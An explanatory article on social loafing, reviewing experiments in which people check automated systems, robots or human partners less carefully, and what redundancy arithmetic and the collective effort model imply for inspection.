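# Social loafing and reduced human effort alongside AI teammates and checkers

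## What social loafing is and how it is measured

Social loafing is putting less effort into a task when sharing it with others than when doing it alone. Psychologists first described it in groups of people, but the partner can also be a machine. Suppose a robot arm in an electronics factory photographs every circuit board and circles each cracked capacitor, scratch or soldering fault in red. A human inspector then looks for defects the robot missed and removes any misplaced marks. Because the robot is almost always right, after a few hundred boards the inspector expects to find nothing new. A board with no added marks looks the same whether the inspector searched it closely or barely at all.

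Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, set up almost exactly this job in a Berlin laboratory, with students as the inspectors. The arrangement is a form of redundancy, in which two or more checkers examine the same item so that one can catch what another misses. The checking is sequential because the human follows the robot; in parallel checking, both would work at the same time. The red marks let the inspector see the robot's findings, whereas in a blinded check the second checker works without seeing what the first one found.

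*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) gives the standard engineering argument for redundancy. If one component fails one time in ten, two independent components both fail only one time in a hundred. If the components are checkers and a failure is a missed defect, one defect in a hundred becomes an escaped error, meaning an error that remains after every check. But checkers are not independent when they know that someone else is doing the same work, or when a person can see a robot's marks. If the inspector relaxes because the robot went first, and now misses three defects in ten instead of one, three in a hundred escape. That is still far fewer than the robot would miss by itself, but it is three times what the factory expected, and the factory may have no way of noticing.

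### Lost effort and lost coordination

The oldest evidence comes from rope pulling. In 1927 the German psychologist Walther Moede briefly summarized tests in which a researcher named Ringelmann had workers pull on a rope alone and in groups. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that one worker pulled about 63 kg on average and eight together pulled 248 kg, or 49% of the sum of their solo efforts.

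That shortfall does not prove that anyone tried less hard, because eight people may pull at slightly different moments or angles and waste some of their force even at full effort. To detect loafing, an experimenter has to remove the coordination problem and see whether a loss remains.

Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, used pretend groups to separate reduced effort from poor coordination. They first repeated the rope test with 17 real groups of six male students. Then they tested 36 students individually, each with five confederates posing as participants. Everyone who pulled wore a blindfold, on the pretext that the study was about visual feedback. The confederates stood behind the real participant, swayed the rope by an inch or two and made sounds of exertion, but did not pull. The gauge therefore recorded only the participant's pull, and poor coordination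 could not reduce it. Only the number of people he thought were pulling with him changed between trials. None of the participants became suspicious.

Latané and colleagues noticed a problem with this design. Participants knew that whoever was not pulling stood and watched, so a smaller pulling group also had a larger audience. People might have pulled harder alone because more people were watching, rather than pulled less in groups because others were pulling with them. Latané and colleagues therefore kept the audience size constant while varying how many people worked together. They used shouting as the task because it needs less cumbersome equipment than rope pulling. Six groups of six male students wore blindfolds and headphones, which played a recording of a shouting crowd at 90 decibels that drowned out everything, including their own voices. The students could not see or hear one another,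 so the experimenters were the only audience on every trial. Before each trial, the students heard a taped announcement of who was to shout. On some trials, the experimenters switched one student's headset to a different track, so that he heard that one other person or the whole group would shout with him, while the other five heard that he would shout alone.

Here is output per person in both experiments, as a share of what people produced alone. The loss in the pretend groups does not come from poor coordination.

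| Task | People in the group | Real groups | Pretend groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a rope | 2 | 91% | 90% |
| Pulling a rope | 3 | 82% | 85% |
| Pulling a rope | 6 | 78% | 86% |
| Shouting | 2 | 66% | 82% |
| Shouting | 6 | 36% | 74% |

Loafing causes most of the loss in rope pulling, though Ingham and colleagues caution that small differences in procedure rule out a strict comparison of their two studies. Coordination matters more in shouting, because sound waves partly cancel and voices point in different directions. Loafing explains 18 of the 34 percentage points lost when pairs shout and 26 of the 64 lost in groups of six, or about half by Latané and colleagues' rounding. In an earlier experiment of theirs, students clapped and cheered in full view of one another, and real groups produced similar totals, with pairs reaching 71% of capacity, fours 51% and sixes 40%.

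The top row for each task is the most relevant to someone paired with a single machine. One imagined partner lowered effort by about a tenth in rope pulling and nearly a fifth in shouting. Further partners had a smaller effect, and in rope pulling the decline stopped after the second partner. For shouting, Latané and colleagues fitted a curve in which each person's effort is proportional to group size raised to the power of −0.14, so doubling the group lowers individual effort by about 9%. They had only three group sizes to fit, so the exact shape of the curve deserves little weight.

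These results may not fully carry over to inspection work. The same students shouted both alone and in groups, and Latané and colleagues suggest that some may have saved their strength for the solo trials, when the experimenters could see who had done what. The tasks were also additive, meaning that the group's result was the sum of everyone's effort, and more was always better. In checking, one person finding a defect is enough, and a second checker contributes only what the first one missed. Checking is also mental work. The closest early evidence, which relies on self-reported effort, is a 1977 experiment by Petty, Harkins and others, which Latané and colleagues cite. People judging poems and editorials reported less mental effort when they were among other anonymous judges than when they alone were responsible.

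### The collective effort model

Of the explanations for social loafing that Latané and colleagues considered, identifiability bears most on checking. Identifiability is the degree to which one person's contribution can be told apart from the partner's and judged. When only the group's total counts, people can slack unnoticed, and those who work hard get no particular credit. If a group of *n* people shares the reward for its total equally, each member gets back only 1/*n* of whatever extra they contribute, so the incentive in a group of six is a sixth of the solo incentive. Yet the students in the pretend groups of six still shouted at 74% of their solo level, a much smaller drop in effort than this simple account would suggest. Either people do not feel the incentive shrink that fast, or other motives keep them working.

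In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams (the latter had worked on the shouting experiments) put forward a more general account, the collective effort model. In it, people work on a shared task only as far as they expect their own effort to bring about an outcome they value. That expectation runs through a chain, and the model treats the chain as a product:

*motivation = (effort → own performance) × (own performance → group performance) × (group performance → outcome) × (value of the outcome)*

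Consider an example with invented numbers, in which an inspector works alone. Trying harder reliably improves her search, so the first link is 0.9. Nobody else checks the boards, so the second link is 1.0. Good checking mostly keeps faulty boards away from customers, so the third link is 0.8, and she values that outcome at 10 on an arbitrary scale. The product is 7.2. If a reliable robot checks the boards before she does, her own search makes little difference to the joint result. The second link drops to 0.2 while the other values stay the same, so the product falls to 1.44, a fifth of what it was. A bonus that doubled the value of the outcome would raise the product only to 2.88.

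If motivation depended on the average of the three links instead, the same change would lower that average only from 0.90 to 0.63. The claim is that motivation is low when any one link is close to zero, however strong the other two are. It does not assume that inspectors do these calculations.

Karau and Williams published the model together with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier loafing experiments. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch summarise the conditions under which it found more loafing:

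- Others have little chance of evaluating the individual's contribution (low identifiability).
- The task has little value to the person doing it.
- The person expects the co-worker to perform well.
- The person's contribution duplicates what others contribute.

These conditions fit the chain fairly well. Low identifiability weakens the link between a person's performance and any personal consequence, and a dull task makes the outcome less valuable to them. A capable partner and a duplicated contribution both weaken the second link, between a person's own performance and the group's. An inspector who follows a good robot has a capable partner and duplicates its work, and the inspector's own contribution is often hard to identify too. Separate experiments are needed to test whether people form the same expectations about a machine as about a colleague.

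The collective effort model also allows for gains in effort. If a partner is weak and the outcome matters, one's own contribution may decide the result, and the model then predicts more effort. Company can also raise effort through social facilitation, in which people often do simple, well-practised tasks better in the presence of others. Research on effort gains and research on effort losses were largely separate until Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021) combined them in one meta-analysis, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, according to their university, TU Dortmund (2021). They extended the collective effort model to cover both gains and losses. A drop in effort beside a machine therefore needs to be tested for in each setting, and an experiment that finds none does not contradict the theory.

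### Diffusion of responsibility, complacency and reliance

People may also do less because of diffusion of responsibility, which means feeling less responsible for an outcome because others could also act on it. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard someone having an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four unseen people could hear it too. Those who thought others were listening felt less personal responsibility and were slower to report the emergency.

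Diffusion of responsibility is a feeling, while loafing is a change in effort. The feeling can lead to loafing, and Ingham and colleagues offered reduced responsibility as one explanation for the weaker pulls in their pretend groups. But either can occur without the other. An inspector may feel fully answerable for a board and still search it lightly because she expects to find nothing. Another may think the robot is in charge and still search thoroughly, out of habit or because a supervisor is standing there. An experiment that measures only how responsible people feel therefore doesn't measure loafing.

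In automation research, complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its actual error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, which Cymek and colleagues call an error of commission, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, which they call an error of omission. In the circuit-board example, leaving a false red mark in place would be an error of commission, and passing an unmarked crack an error of omission.

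Loafing and complacency can look identical from outside, but they are defined differently. Loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than the same person, or a similar person, would put in alone, while complacency is monitoring less than the situation requires. A lone operator who has stopped watching a reliable control system is complacent, but on the usual definition is loafing only if the system counts as a teammate. Automation bias describes the resulting mistake, whatever its cause.

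Checking less can also be the right decision. Rational reliance means checking less because the expected benefit of another check doesn't justify the time and effort it takes. Determining when this is true requires figures for the machine's error rate, the harm an error does, and the time and effort a check takes. An inspector who halves her search time after seeing the robot succeed hundreds of times has reduced her effort, but that alone isn't enough to judge whether she was careless or sensible.

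Risk compensation occurs when people take less care because they expect a safeguard to catch or soften their mistakes. In a chain of checks, it usually affects the person who comes first, such as an engineer who lays out a board less carefully because it will be inspected later. An inspector who searches less carefully because a robot has already checked the board is instead loafing or relying on the robot.

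### Why the measures can disagree

In the rope-pulling and shouting experiments, effort and output were nearly the same thing, and a gauge could measure both. No instrument measures attention directly, so researchers who study checking use several proxies, each of which can change while the others stay the same.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch blurred the pictures of their circuit boards and gave participants a small square window that sharpened the area under it. Software recorded how much of each board a participant uncovered and how long that took. Students working alone and students working after the robot both uncovered almost the whole board, took their time and rated their effort as high. Yet those working after the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed. The researchers suspect that these students kept searching but paid less attention. The area searched shows where a person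 could have seen a defect, but not whether they were really looking.

Inspection time is a similarly weak measure of effort. A long inspection may reflect care, tiredness or distraction, and a short one may reflect skill. When a machine has marked the boards, inspectors also spend some of their time confirming its marks, so they can spend less time searching the unmarked parts even if the total time is the same.

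Counting checks works better where each check is a deliberate act. Cymek and colleagues had participants supervise a simulated chemical process and counted a cross-check as complete only if the person opened both readings needed to verify the system's diagnosis. People who believed that a partner was monitoring the same process made fewer complete checks than people working alone. Self-rated motivation did not differ significantly between the two conditions. A modest difference could easily have gone undetected with 36 participants and a four-point scale, but people may well have cut back without noticing, or without wanting to say so. Even a count of complete checks doesn't show whether people took in the readings they opened.

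The number of errors a person finds is an imprecise measure of effort, although escaped errors are what a factory or a hospital worries about most. A good machine leaves few errors to find. The Berlin robot missed only 5 of the 96 defects on the 320 boards, so finding or missing one defect by luck changed a participant's score by 20 percentage points. Detection also depends on eyesight, skill and how hard the missed defects are to see, so a person who tried hard may still score low.

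People can also report less effort when their measured performance has not dropped. In a 2020 experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, described by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or alongside a human or robot partner. Neither the number of bags nor the number of wrongly filled ones differed between working alone and in a team, but people with the robot tended to report the least effort. The experimenters thought that their performance measures might have been too coarse to detect a real drop, or that participants might have barely felt part of a team.

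## Two people checking the same automated system

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have run several experiments in which two people supervise the same automated system. The experiments show how a second person affects a checker's effort, which gives a baseline for comparison with machine partners. They also test whether adding a second person, as plants and airlines often do, reduces complacency.

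Early evidence suggested that the second person might look less hard too. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

### A simulated chemical plant

In a 2016 experiment, Cymek and colleagues had 36 people, all but one of them students, run a simulated chemical process by doing three jobs at once on a single screen. They ordered chemicals, which meant doing a subtraction within ten seconds, and they drained and refilled cooling vessels by opening valves in the right order. They also supervised an automated system that diagnosed one reaction chamber after another and indicated what it would do, such as lowering the temperature. A full check of a chamber required clicking on two readings. The chamber disappeared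 after five seconds if nobody clicked on either one, and each click kept it on screen for three more seconds. The other two jobs continued during these checks.

Some participants did all three jobs alone. The experimenters told the others that a partner at the next workstation, behind a partition, would supervise the automated system in parallel with them, but that they would do the other two jobs alone. The experimenters introduced the partners to each other and made each wait for the other to type in a network address before the practice run could start. The connection was fake, so the conditions differed only in what people believed about the task. The experimenters also told participants with a partner that only the pair's joint result would count. If either partner caught an error, both would get credit for it, and neither would learn what the other had found.

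Cymek and colleagues wanted participants to trust the automated system as operators trust a real, highly reliable one, so it made no mistakes in any of the 144 trials, which took about 48 minutes in total. The experiment therefore measured how often people checked the system but could not measure how many failures they caught.

People working alone fully checked 112.28 of the 144 diagnoses on average, or 78%. People with a partner checked 84.56, or 59%, about a quarter fewer. When a diagnosis counted as checked if either partner had checked it, pairs averaged 125.00, or 87%. That was not significantly more than people working alone (p = 0.18), and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person.

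Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. A single person checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, or 78%. Two people who each checked 78% independently would together cover 95%, or 137. The pairs in the experiment checked 125, about halfway between 112 and 137. The difference between pairs and single people was not significant, but in a sample this small that is poor evidence that the true difference is zero.

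Changes over the session give the stronger conclusion more support. Participants working alone checked slightly more as time went on, perhaps because they had become quicker, while those with a partner checked slightly less. Pairs were ahead in the first two of the twelve four-minute blocks, but their lead almost vanished in all but one of the later blocks. Real control room operators work far longer than 48 minutes, so the direction of these trends may matter more than the averages.

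### How much slack a pair can afford

A second checker can slacken quite a lot before the pair is no better than one person. By the engineering argument for redundancy, two independent checkers who each catch a share *q* of the errors together catch

*1 − (1 − q)²*

Two checkers who each catch 80% of errors catch 96% together. If both make less effort and each catches only 60%, together they still catch 84%, more than one careful person would alone. The pair loses its advantage only when each person's rate falls to about 55%. The table gives the same calculation for weaker and stronger checkers.

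| One person working alone catches | Two catch together, with no loafing | Two catch together, if each catches a quarter less | The pair's advantage is gone when each catches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 51% | 23% |
| 60% | 84% | 70% | 37% |
| 80% | 96% | 84% | 55% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% | 68% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 92% | 78% |

The more errors a person catches when working alone, the smaller the drop in effort that cancels the benefit of adding a second checker. If one person alone catches 40% of errors, each member of a pair has to catch over two fifths fewer before the second person adds no benefit, but if one person alone catches 95%, a drop of less than a fifth is enough.

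All of this assumes that the two checkers' misses are unrelated. Both may miss an error because it is hard to see, because they had the same training, or because they trust the same machine. If two people each catch 80% of errors and miss the same ones, they catch 80% together, even if neither is loafing. A pair doing no better than one person therefore doesn't prove that either made less effort.

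In Skitka's experiment on flight crews, 144 students flew simulated flights with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Forty-eight students flew alone, and the other 96 flew in two-person crews. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each crew, the pilot pressed all the buttons, and the co-pilot helped watch the instruments while also working through 75 multiplication problems.

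On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member did not significantly change either number. If two people had each missed events at that rate independently, they would both have missed the same event only about 0.6 times out of six. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), a journal article on two-person crews by Skitka, Mosier and others, likewise reports that teams and solo performers were equally likely to miss events the automation had not flagged.

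However, nobody in this experiment recorded who looked at which gauge. The co-pilots may have loafed, or they may have been busy doing multiplication. Both crew members may also have assumed that all was well when the aid gave no alert. Explaining automation bias to participants beforehand did more than adding a person. It cut the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

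### What expecting feedback changes

The Berlin experiments can better distinguish between these explanations because they logged each person's checks. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) used a control-room task much like the one in the 2016 experiment. As Cymek and colleagues describe it, people who believed they had a partner checked the automation less often and were therefore more likely to miss a failure. However, solo participants checked so close to the maximum that a pair could hardly do better. The experiment could therefore show that individuals loafed, but not whether their loafing cancelled out the benefit of a second person.

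In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek reported two more experiments with real failures to find, and split the people who had partners into two groups. One group was told that only the team's performance would be evaluated. The other expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment.

Participants who expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even with their results combined, the pairs did no better than a single person. For a good checker, a 25% loss is near the point where adding a second person stops helping. If a person alone finds 80% of the failures, two people working independently, each with that loss, would together find 84%, a difference that a laboratory experiment could easily fail to detect. If a person alone finds more than about 89%, the pair would find fewer.

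The loss disappeared among people who expected individual feedback. They checked and detected about as well as people working alone, and the pairs now outperformed single operators.

This result points to motivation because people would get the feedback only after the experiment, too late to learn from it during the task. The workload, displays and presence of a partner were the same in both groups. If distraction by the partner or overload from the three jobs had caused people to find fewer failures, a promise of later feedback should have made little difference. They were evidently able to check more, and did so when someone was going to look at their individual results.

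The collective effort model explains this fairly well. The partner still duplicated the work, so each person's checks added as little to the pair's result as before. But with individual feedback, a person's effort can also lead to an outcome they care about, such as looking competent, that doesn't depend on the pair's result.

This argument has a gap, because only people with partners were split by the kind of evaluation they expected. Expecting feedback might make anyone work harder, even someone working alone. If so, it offset the loafing without removing its cause. Testing a solo group that also expected feedback would show whether this is the case. The distinction may not matter much to an employer who only wants careful checks.

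### When one checker follows the other

In many workplaces, the second person checks the work after the first has finished, as when a nurse recalculates a colleague's dose or a second radiologist reads a mammogram. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes two experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022) that used this arrangement in the chemical plant task. Participants again had three jobs, and either one person or two people in sequence did one of them, a quality check on chemicals.

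In one of the two experiments, where the check was blinded, Cymek and Manzey expected loafing in both positions but found none. In the other, second checkers received the verdicts of a highly reliable partner. They did substantially less verification of their own and caught fewer defects. They did not put the saved effort into the job for which they alone were responsible, so the cutback was not a sensible shift of attention to other work.

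First checkers did not reduce their effort in either experiment. Cymek and Manzey had predicted this when the partner could see the first checker's verdicts, since the partner could then judge the first checker. The result is more surprising in the blinded experiment, where the partner could not see those verdicts.

Although the second check was less thorough, pairs in both experiments verified more chemicals and caught more defects than people working alone. Hiding the first person's verdicts preserved the second person's effort, but the second person still added something when the verdicts were visible.

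The comparison does not show what lowered the effort. Second checkers who see a partner's verdicts also learn how reliable the partner is, and in the experiment without blinding the partner was very reliable. Other work suggests that reliability matters a great deal. Cymek describes a laboratory study of document checking in which the second person spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

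People's effort seems to depend less on a partner's reputation than on the errors they can see. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) had participants look for flaws in inspection data and told some second checkers that a very experienced colleague had already checked it. These second checkers did not reduce their effort. According to Cymek, the supposed expert had found only 66% of the flaws, so the second checkers could see that many remained. Bertović's first inspectors, who believed that someone would repeat their work, also tried as hard as inspectors working alone.

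### A search for rare targets

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing jobs and made the task resemble mammography. Participants searched 320 grainy images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only one image in ten contained an E, 36 in all. As in the circuit-board experiment, the images were blurred and participants had to uncover them with a small movable window. Four images appeared at a time, and their frame turned pink after 36 seconds to encourage participants to move on, but they could take longer.

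After exclusions, the blinded version had 60 participants, with 20 working alone, 19 as first inspectors and 21 as second inspectors. All three groups covered similar areas and took similar amounts of time. People working alone found 40% of the targets, first inspectors 50% and second inspectors 46%, but these differences could be due to chance. Pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% that two independent people would find if each worked at the solo rate. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for one person.

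Cymek could expect to detect only large differences between groups of this size, so a little loafing might have gone unnoticed. Still, people in pairs found more targets on average than people working alone, which is the opposite of what loafing would produce.

In the version without blinding, second inspectors saw the first inspector's marks and searched for significantly less time. They had as many detected targets as the first inspectors and fewer false alarms, and the pair again outperformed a single person. Because second inspectors could see the marks, equal numbers of detected targets are weaker evidence of equal attention here than in the blinded version. Some of the reduction in search time may have been harmless, because confirming a marked target takes less time than finding one.

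Evidence from real mammography is less clear. Some of the studies that Cymek reviews found that double reading detects slightly more cancers, others found no difference, and one found that the additional false alarms outweighed the additional cancers detected. In a comparison of blinded and non-blinded second readings, the blinded readings detected marginally more cancers but produced slightly more false alarms. None of these studies measured how much effort the radiologists made.

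### Why some pairs kept their advantage

Pairs gained little or nothing in the parallel experiments in which only the team's result counted. They kept a clear advantage in the sequential experiments, and in the parallel one where people expected individual feedback. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this pattern isn't enough to conclude that working in sequence protects against loafing.

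One difference is how well people did alone. In the letter search, a person alone detected only 40%, so by the arithmetic above, each member of a pair would have had to detect over two fifths less than they did alone before the pair did no better than one person. In the parallel control-room experiments, people on their own already checked most or nearly all of what they could, which left a second person far less to add. The same proportional loss of effort can therefore eliminate the benefit of a second person in one task and barely reduce it in another.

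That explains why pairs kept their advantage, but not why blinded checkers showed no loafing. Joint evaluation alone does not seem to cause loafing, because participants in the blinded letter search kept up their effort even though they were told, as in the control room, that only the pair's combined result would count. Competing jobs are not enough to cause it either, because Cymek and Manzey's blinded checkers had three jobs and did not loaf.

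Task difficulty may be part of the answer. Cymek points out that people loaf less on hard tasks, where they feel their contribution is needed and does not just repeat a partner's. Someone searching for faint letters has good reason to expect a partner to miss some. In the control room, one diligent person could verify nearly every diagnosis by clicking on two readings, so a second person's check may well have seemed pointless. To test whether timing also matters, an experiment would have to give the same task to parallel and sequential pairs.

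### More than two checkers

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding people can make a system less reliable. He wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan gave three ways this could backfire. An extra guard might be working with the attackers and defeat the whole defence. Guards might shirk because they expect others to act, which is loafing through diffusion of responsibility. Managers who feel safer might take bigger risks, a form of risk compensation.

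In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) applied the point about shirking to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently crashed because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspected that the error got through partly because there were so many reviewers. This is a guess from a single case, and the reviewers could equally have shared a blind spot.

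Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model, which Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, sets out and criticises. One guard is 75% effective, and every added guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of each. Bunn compares this with a version in which every added guard instead multiplies each person's effectiveness by 0.85. The results for the whole group, worked out with the same formula as for pairs, diverge quickly:

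| Number of guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's version, a second person still helps. The collapse comes later, because he assumes that the sixth guard reduces everyone's effort as much as the second did. Bunn finds the multiplying version more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think each guard has become useless. The rope-pulling and shouting experiments also support it, because the first partner lowered effort more than later ones did. But Sagan's figure looks low for the first partner, since a single partner in the simulated chemical plant lowered the share of diagnoses a person checked by 19 percentage points.

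Guards differ from inspectors in ways that could make each guard more or less effective as the group grows. Bunn notes that guards at some American plants expected to be outgunned and said they would probably run. With more colleagues, they might stand and fight instead.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, turned Sagan's three hypotheses into a computer simulation of a facility that keeps hiring guards until its security seems adequate. In the simulation, the danger of infiltrators made security fall as the force grew. Shirking by itself only meant that the facility needed more guards for the same protection, but it also made the infiltration problem worse. Because the simulation only works out what its assumptions imply, it cannot show how much real guards shirk. Bunn knew of no public data on that question and proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear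 facilities already stage to test their defences.

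## People inspecting circuit boards after a robot

When two people check the same system, both can put in less effort. A robot doesn't get bored or rely on its partner, so in a human–robot pair only the human can reduce their effort. *Lean back or lean in?*, the Berlin circuit-board experiment, tested 42 students for this loss of effort.

### How the experiment worked

The robot was a Panda, an industrial arm. Before starting, every student watched it hold a webcam over nine circuit boards, pausing about 10 cm above each as if taking a picture. A cable ran from the robot to the student's computer. The student then worked behind a partition and could hear the experimenter bringing the robot new trays. But the robot inspected nothing, and the researchers had chosen beforehand which defects to mark in red. No student expressed doubts, although all had a background in human factors, the study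 of how people work with machines.

Students working alone saw the same demonstration, but the experimenters told them that the robot would inspect a different set of boards. Both groups had a robot working nearby, so its noise or mere presence cannot explain a difference between them.

Everyone searched the same 320 images in four blocks of 80, with four images on the screen at a time and a picture of a flawless board beside them. Each block contained 24 defects. Students working alone saw no marks. Students working after the robot saw red marks around every defect in the first three blocks, but around only 19 of the 24 in the last block. The task took about 90 minutes, and nobody was told how well they were doing.

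The two groups searched almost equally thoroughly. In every block, both uncovered between 87.5% and 92% of each board on average. Both sped up, from about 19 seconds per board in the first block to about 11 seconds in the last two blocks. Afterwards, both strongly agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search and said they felt responsible for it. None of these measures differed significantly between the groups.

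The groups did differ on the five defects that the robot had missed. Students working alone found 4.23 of them on average, and those working after the robot found 3.30. The averages imply that 22 students worked alone and 20 worked after the robot. Those working alone therefore missed 17 of 110 chances to find a defect (15%), and those working after the robot missed 34 of 100 (34%).

### Looking without seeing

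The researchers had expected people working after the robot to search a smaller area for less time. They found no such difference, so they attributed the missed defects to reduced attention, which they call "looking but not seeing". Speed alone could not explain the missed defects, because people working alone searched just as fast and found most of the defects on their boards.

Two earlier findings suggested the idea. In a 2012 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, people working with an automated assistant opened the information they needed to catch one of its errors, but they missed the error and did not know what the information had been. In a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, most pilots scanned the cockpit display showing the automation's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

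These findings make the explanation plausible, but the circuit-board experiment could not test it directly because the software tracked the mouse, not the students' eyes. A student could drag the sharp window across a board while looking mostly at the red marks. Another might notice a faint scratch and decide that it didn't count as a defect because the robot had passed it. The software would record the same area and time in both cases.

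Cymek's letter search provides some evidence for the last possibility. Second inspectors who could see a reliable partner's marks raised 0.42 false alarms on average, compared with 1.58 among people working alone. They seem to have needed more convincing before adding a mark. The circuit-board researchers did not include false alarms in their outcome measures, so they could not check for the same reluctance.

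An eye-tracking experiment points to another possibility, that people never look at the fault. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, gave 30 people up to five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. A simulated AI system gave its verdict first. In half of these trials, it also put a red box around any fault it reported. Overall, the boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7%. But when a box surrounded an intact bar and the real fault was elsewhere, people spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often.

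The time limit may have encouraged people to skip parts of the mould, whereas the circuit-board students had no time limit. Still, the experiment shows that visible marks can change where people look, which a mouse-controlled window may not detect. Müller and colleagues also found large differences between individuals, as did the circuit-board study. Scores on the five defects the robot missed varied much more among people working after the robot (a standard deviation of 1.59, against 0.92 for people working alone), so some of them probably searched as carefully as anyone while others missed most of these defects.

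The statistical tests of area and search time also covered only the first three blocks, when the robot had marked everything and there was nothing to miss, whereas the researchers compared detection in the fourth. The averages for area and time in the fourth block look similar too, but the tests do not show that people who were missing defects searched as thoroughly as people working alone.

### How strong the evidence is

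The evidence for loafing rests on the difference in defects found, which is of borderline statistical significance. The researchers compared the groups with a rank test and reported Z = −1.83 and p = .029. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the groups do not really differ. A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction, while a two-sided test counts those in either direction.

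A Z of −1.83 gives a one-sided p of .034 and a two-sided p of .067. The reported effect size, r = .292, implies a Z slightly further from zero, −1.89, which matches the researchers' p of .029 only if the test is one-sided. The two-sided p would be .058. With either Z, the result is significant at the usual .05 cut-off only in a one-sided test.

A good reason to prefer the two-sided test is that an improvement would also have been a real finding. The paper cites research in which a robot's presence affected people's performance much as human company does, which can include improving it on simple tasks. A one-sided test is still defensible, because the researchers had predicted that people working after the robot would do worse.

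The result also depends on the choice of test. A t-test that allows for the unequal spread, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, gives a two-sided p of about .03. This test suits the data less well, because scores can only be whole numbers from zero to five and many are near the top. The same calculation gives a range of about 0.1 to 1.8 defects out of five for the true difference. The data suggest some loss, but its size could be trivial or very large.

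The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers advertised two studies, a "Human–robot-collaboration study" and a "Visual-inspection study", so that students would know in advance whether they would be working with a robot. Students who sign up to work with a robot may trust robots more or be less keen on searching images closely. Random assignment would have dealt with this.

The lack of a difference in area, time and self-rated effort is also weak evidence, because the researchers chose a sample size that would reliably detect only large differences between groups. They also suspect that people loaf more outside the laboratory, where they feel less observed. In comments published by Robohub, a robotics news site, Cymek called for tests in real workplaces with skilled workers who routinely work with robots. Such workers might loaf more over a long shift, or less because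 a missed defect has consequences for them.

### Rare defects, trust and visible marks

The researchers did not ask the students whether they felt part of a team, and they acknowledge that the partition and the lack of direct interaction probably kept any such feeling weak. People working after the robot also had a different search task from people working alone, which could explain the result without any feeling of teamwork. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, nevertheless reported the experiment as a sign that people are starting to see robots as teammates.

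People working alone had a defect to find on 21 of every 80 boards. People working after the robot had no new defects to find on the first 240 boards, then five on the last 80. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It is a serious problem in breast screening, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

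*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and others in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Rarity alone can therefore more than double the miss rate. The miss rate of people inspecting after the robot was also a little more than double that of people working alone. This comparison is rough because the images and proportions differed, but it shows that rarity could explain the whole result.

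When targets are rare, people may give up sooner because their quitting threshold, the time they will search before deciding that nothing is there, has dropped. They may also demand stronger evidence before they call something a target. The similar search times count against a lower quitting threshold. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, people who found targets faster also gave up sooner on images without one, by as much as 25%. Red marks make defects very quick to find, so one would expect students working after the robot to move on sooner from unmarked boards, but their average search times were no shorter. Demanding stronger evidence need not change the area searched or the time spent, so the circuit-board measures could not distinguish it from looking without seeing.

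The lack of feedback makes rarity a less certain explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people looked for road hazards or identified abnormal blood cells. Rarity made the participants more reluctant to report a target, but only when they received feedback. Feedback seems to matter because people learn from it how rare the targets are. The Berlin students received none, but those working after the robot may have learned that targets were rare from the 240 boards on which they found nothing to add.

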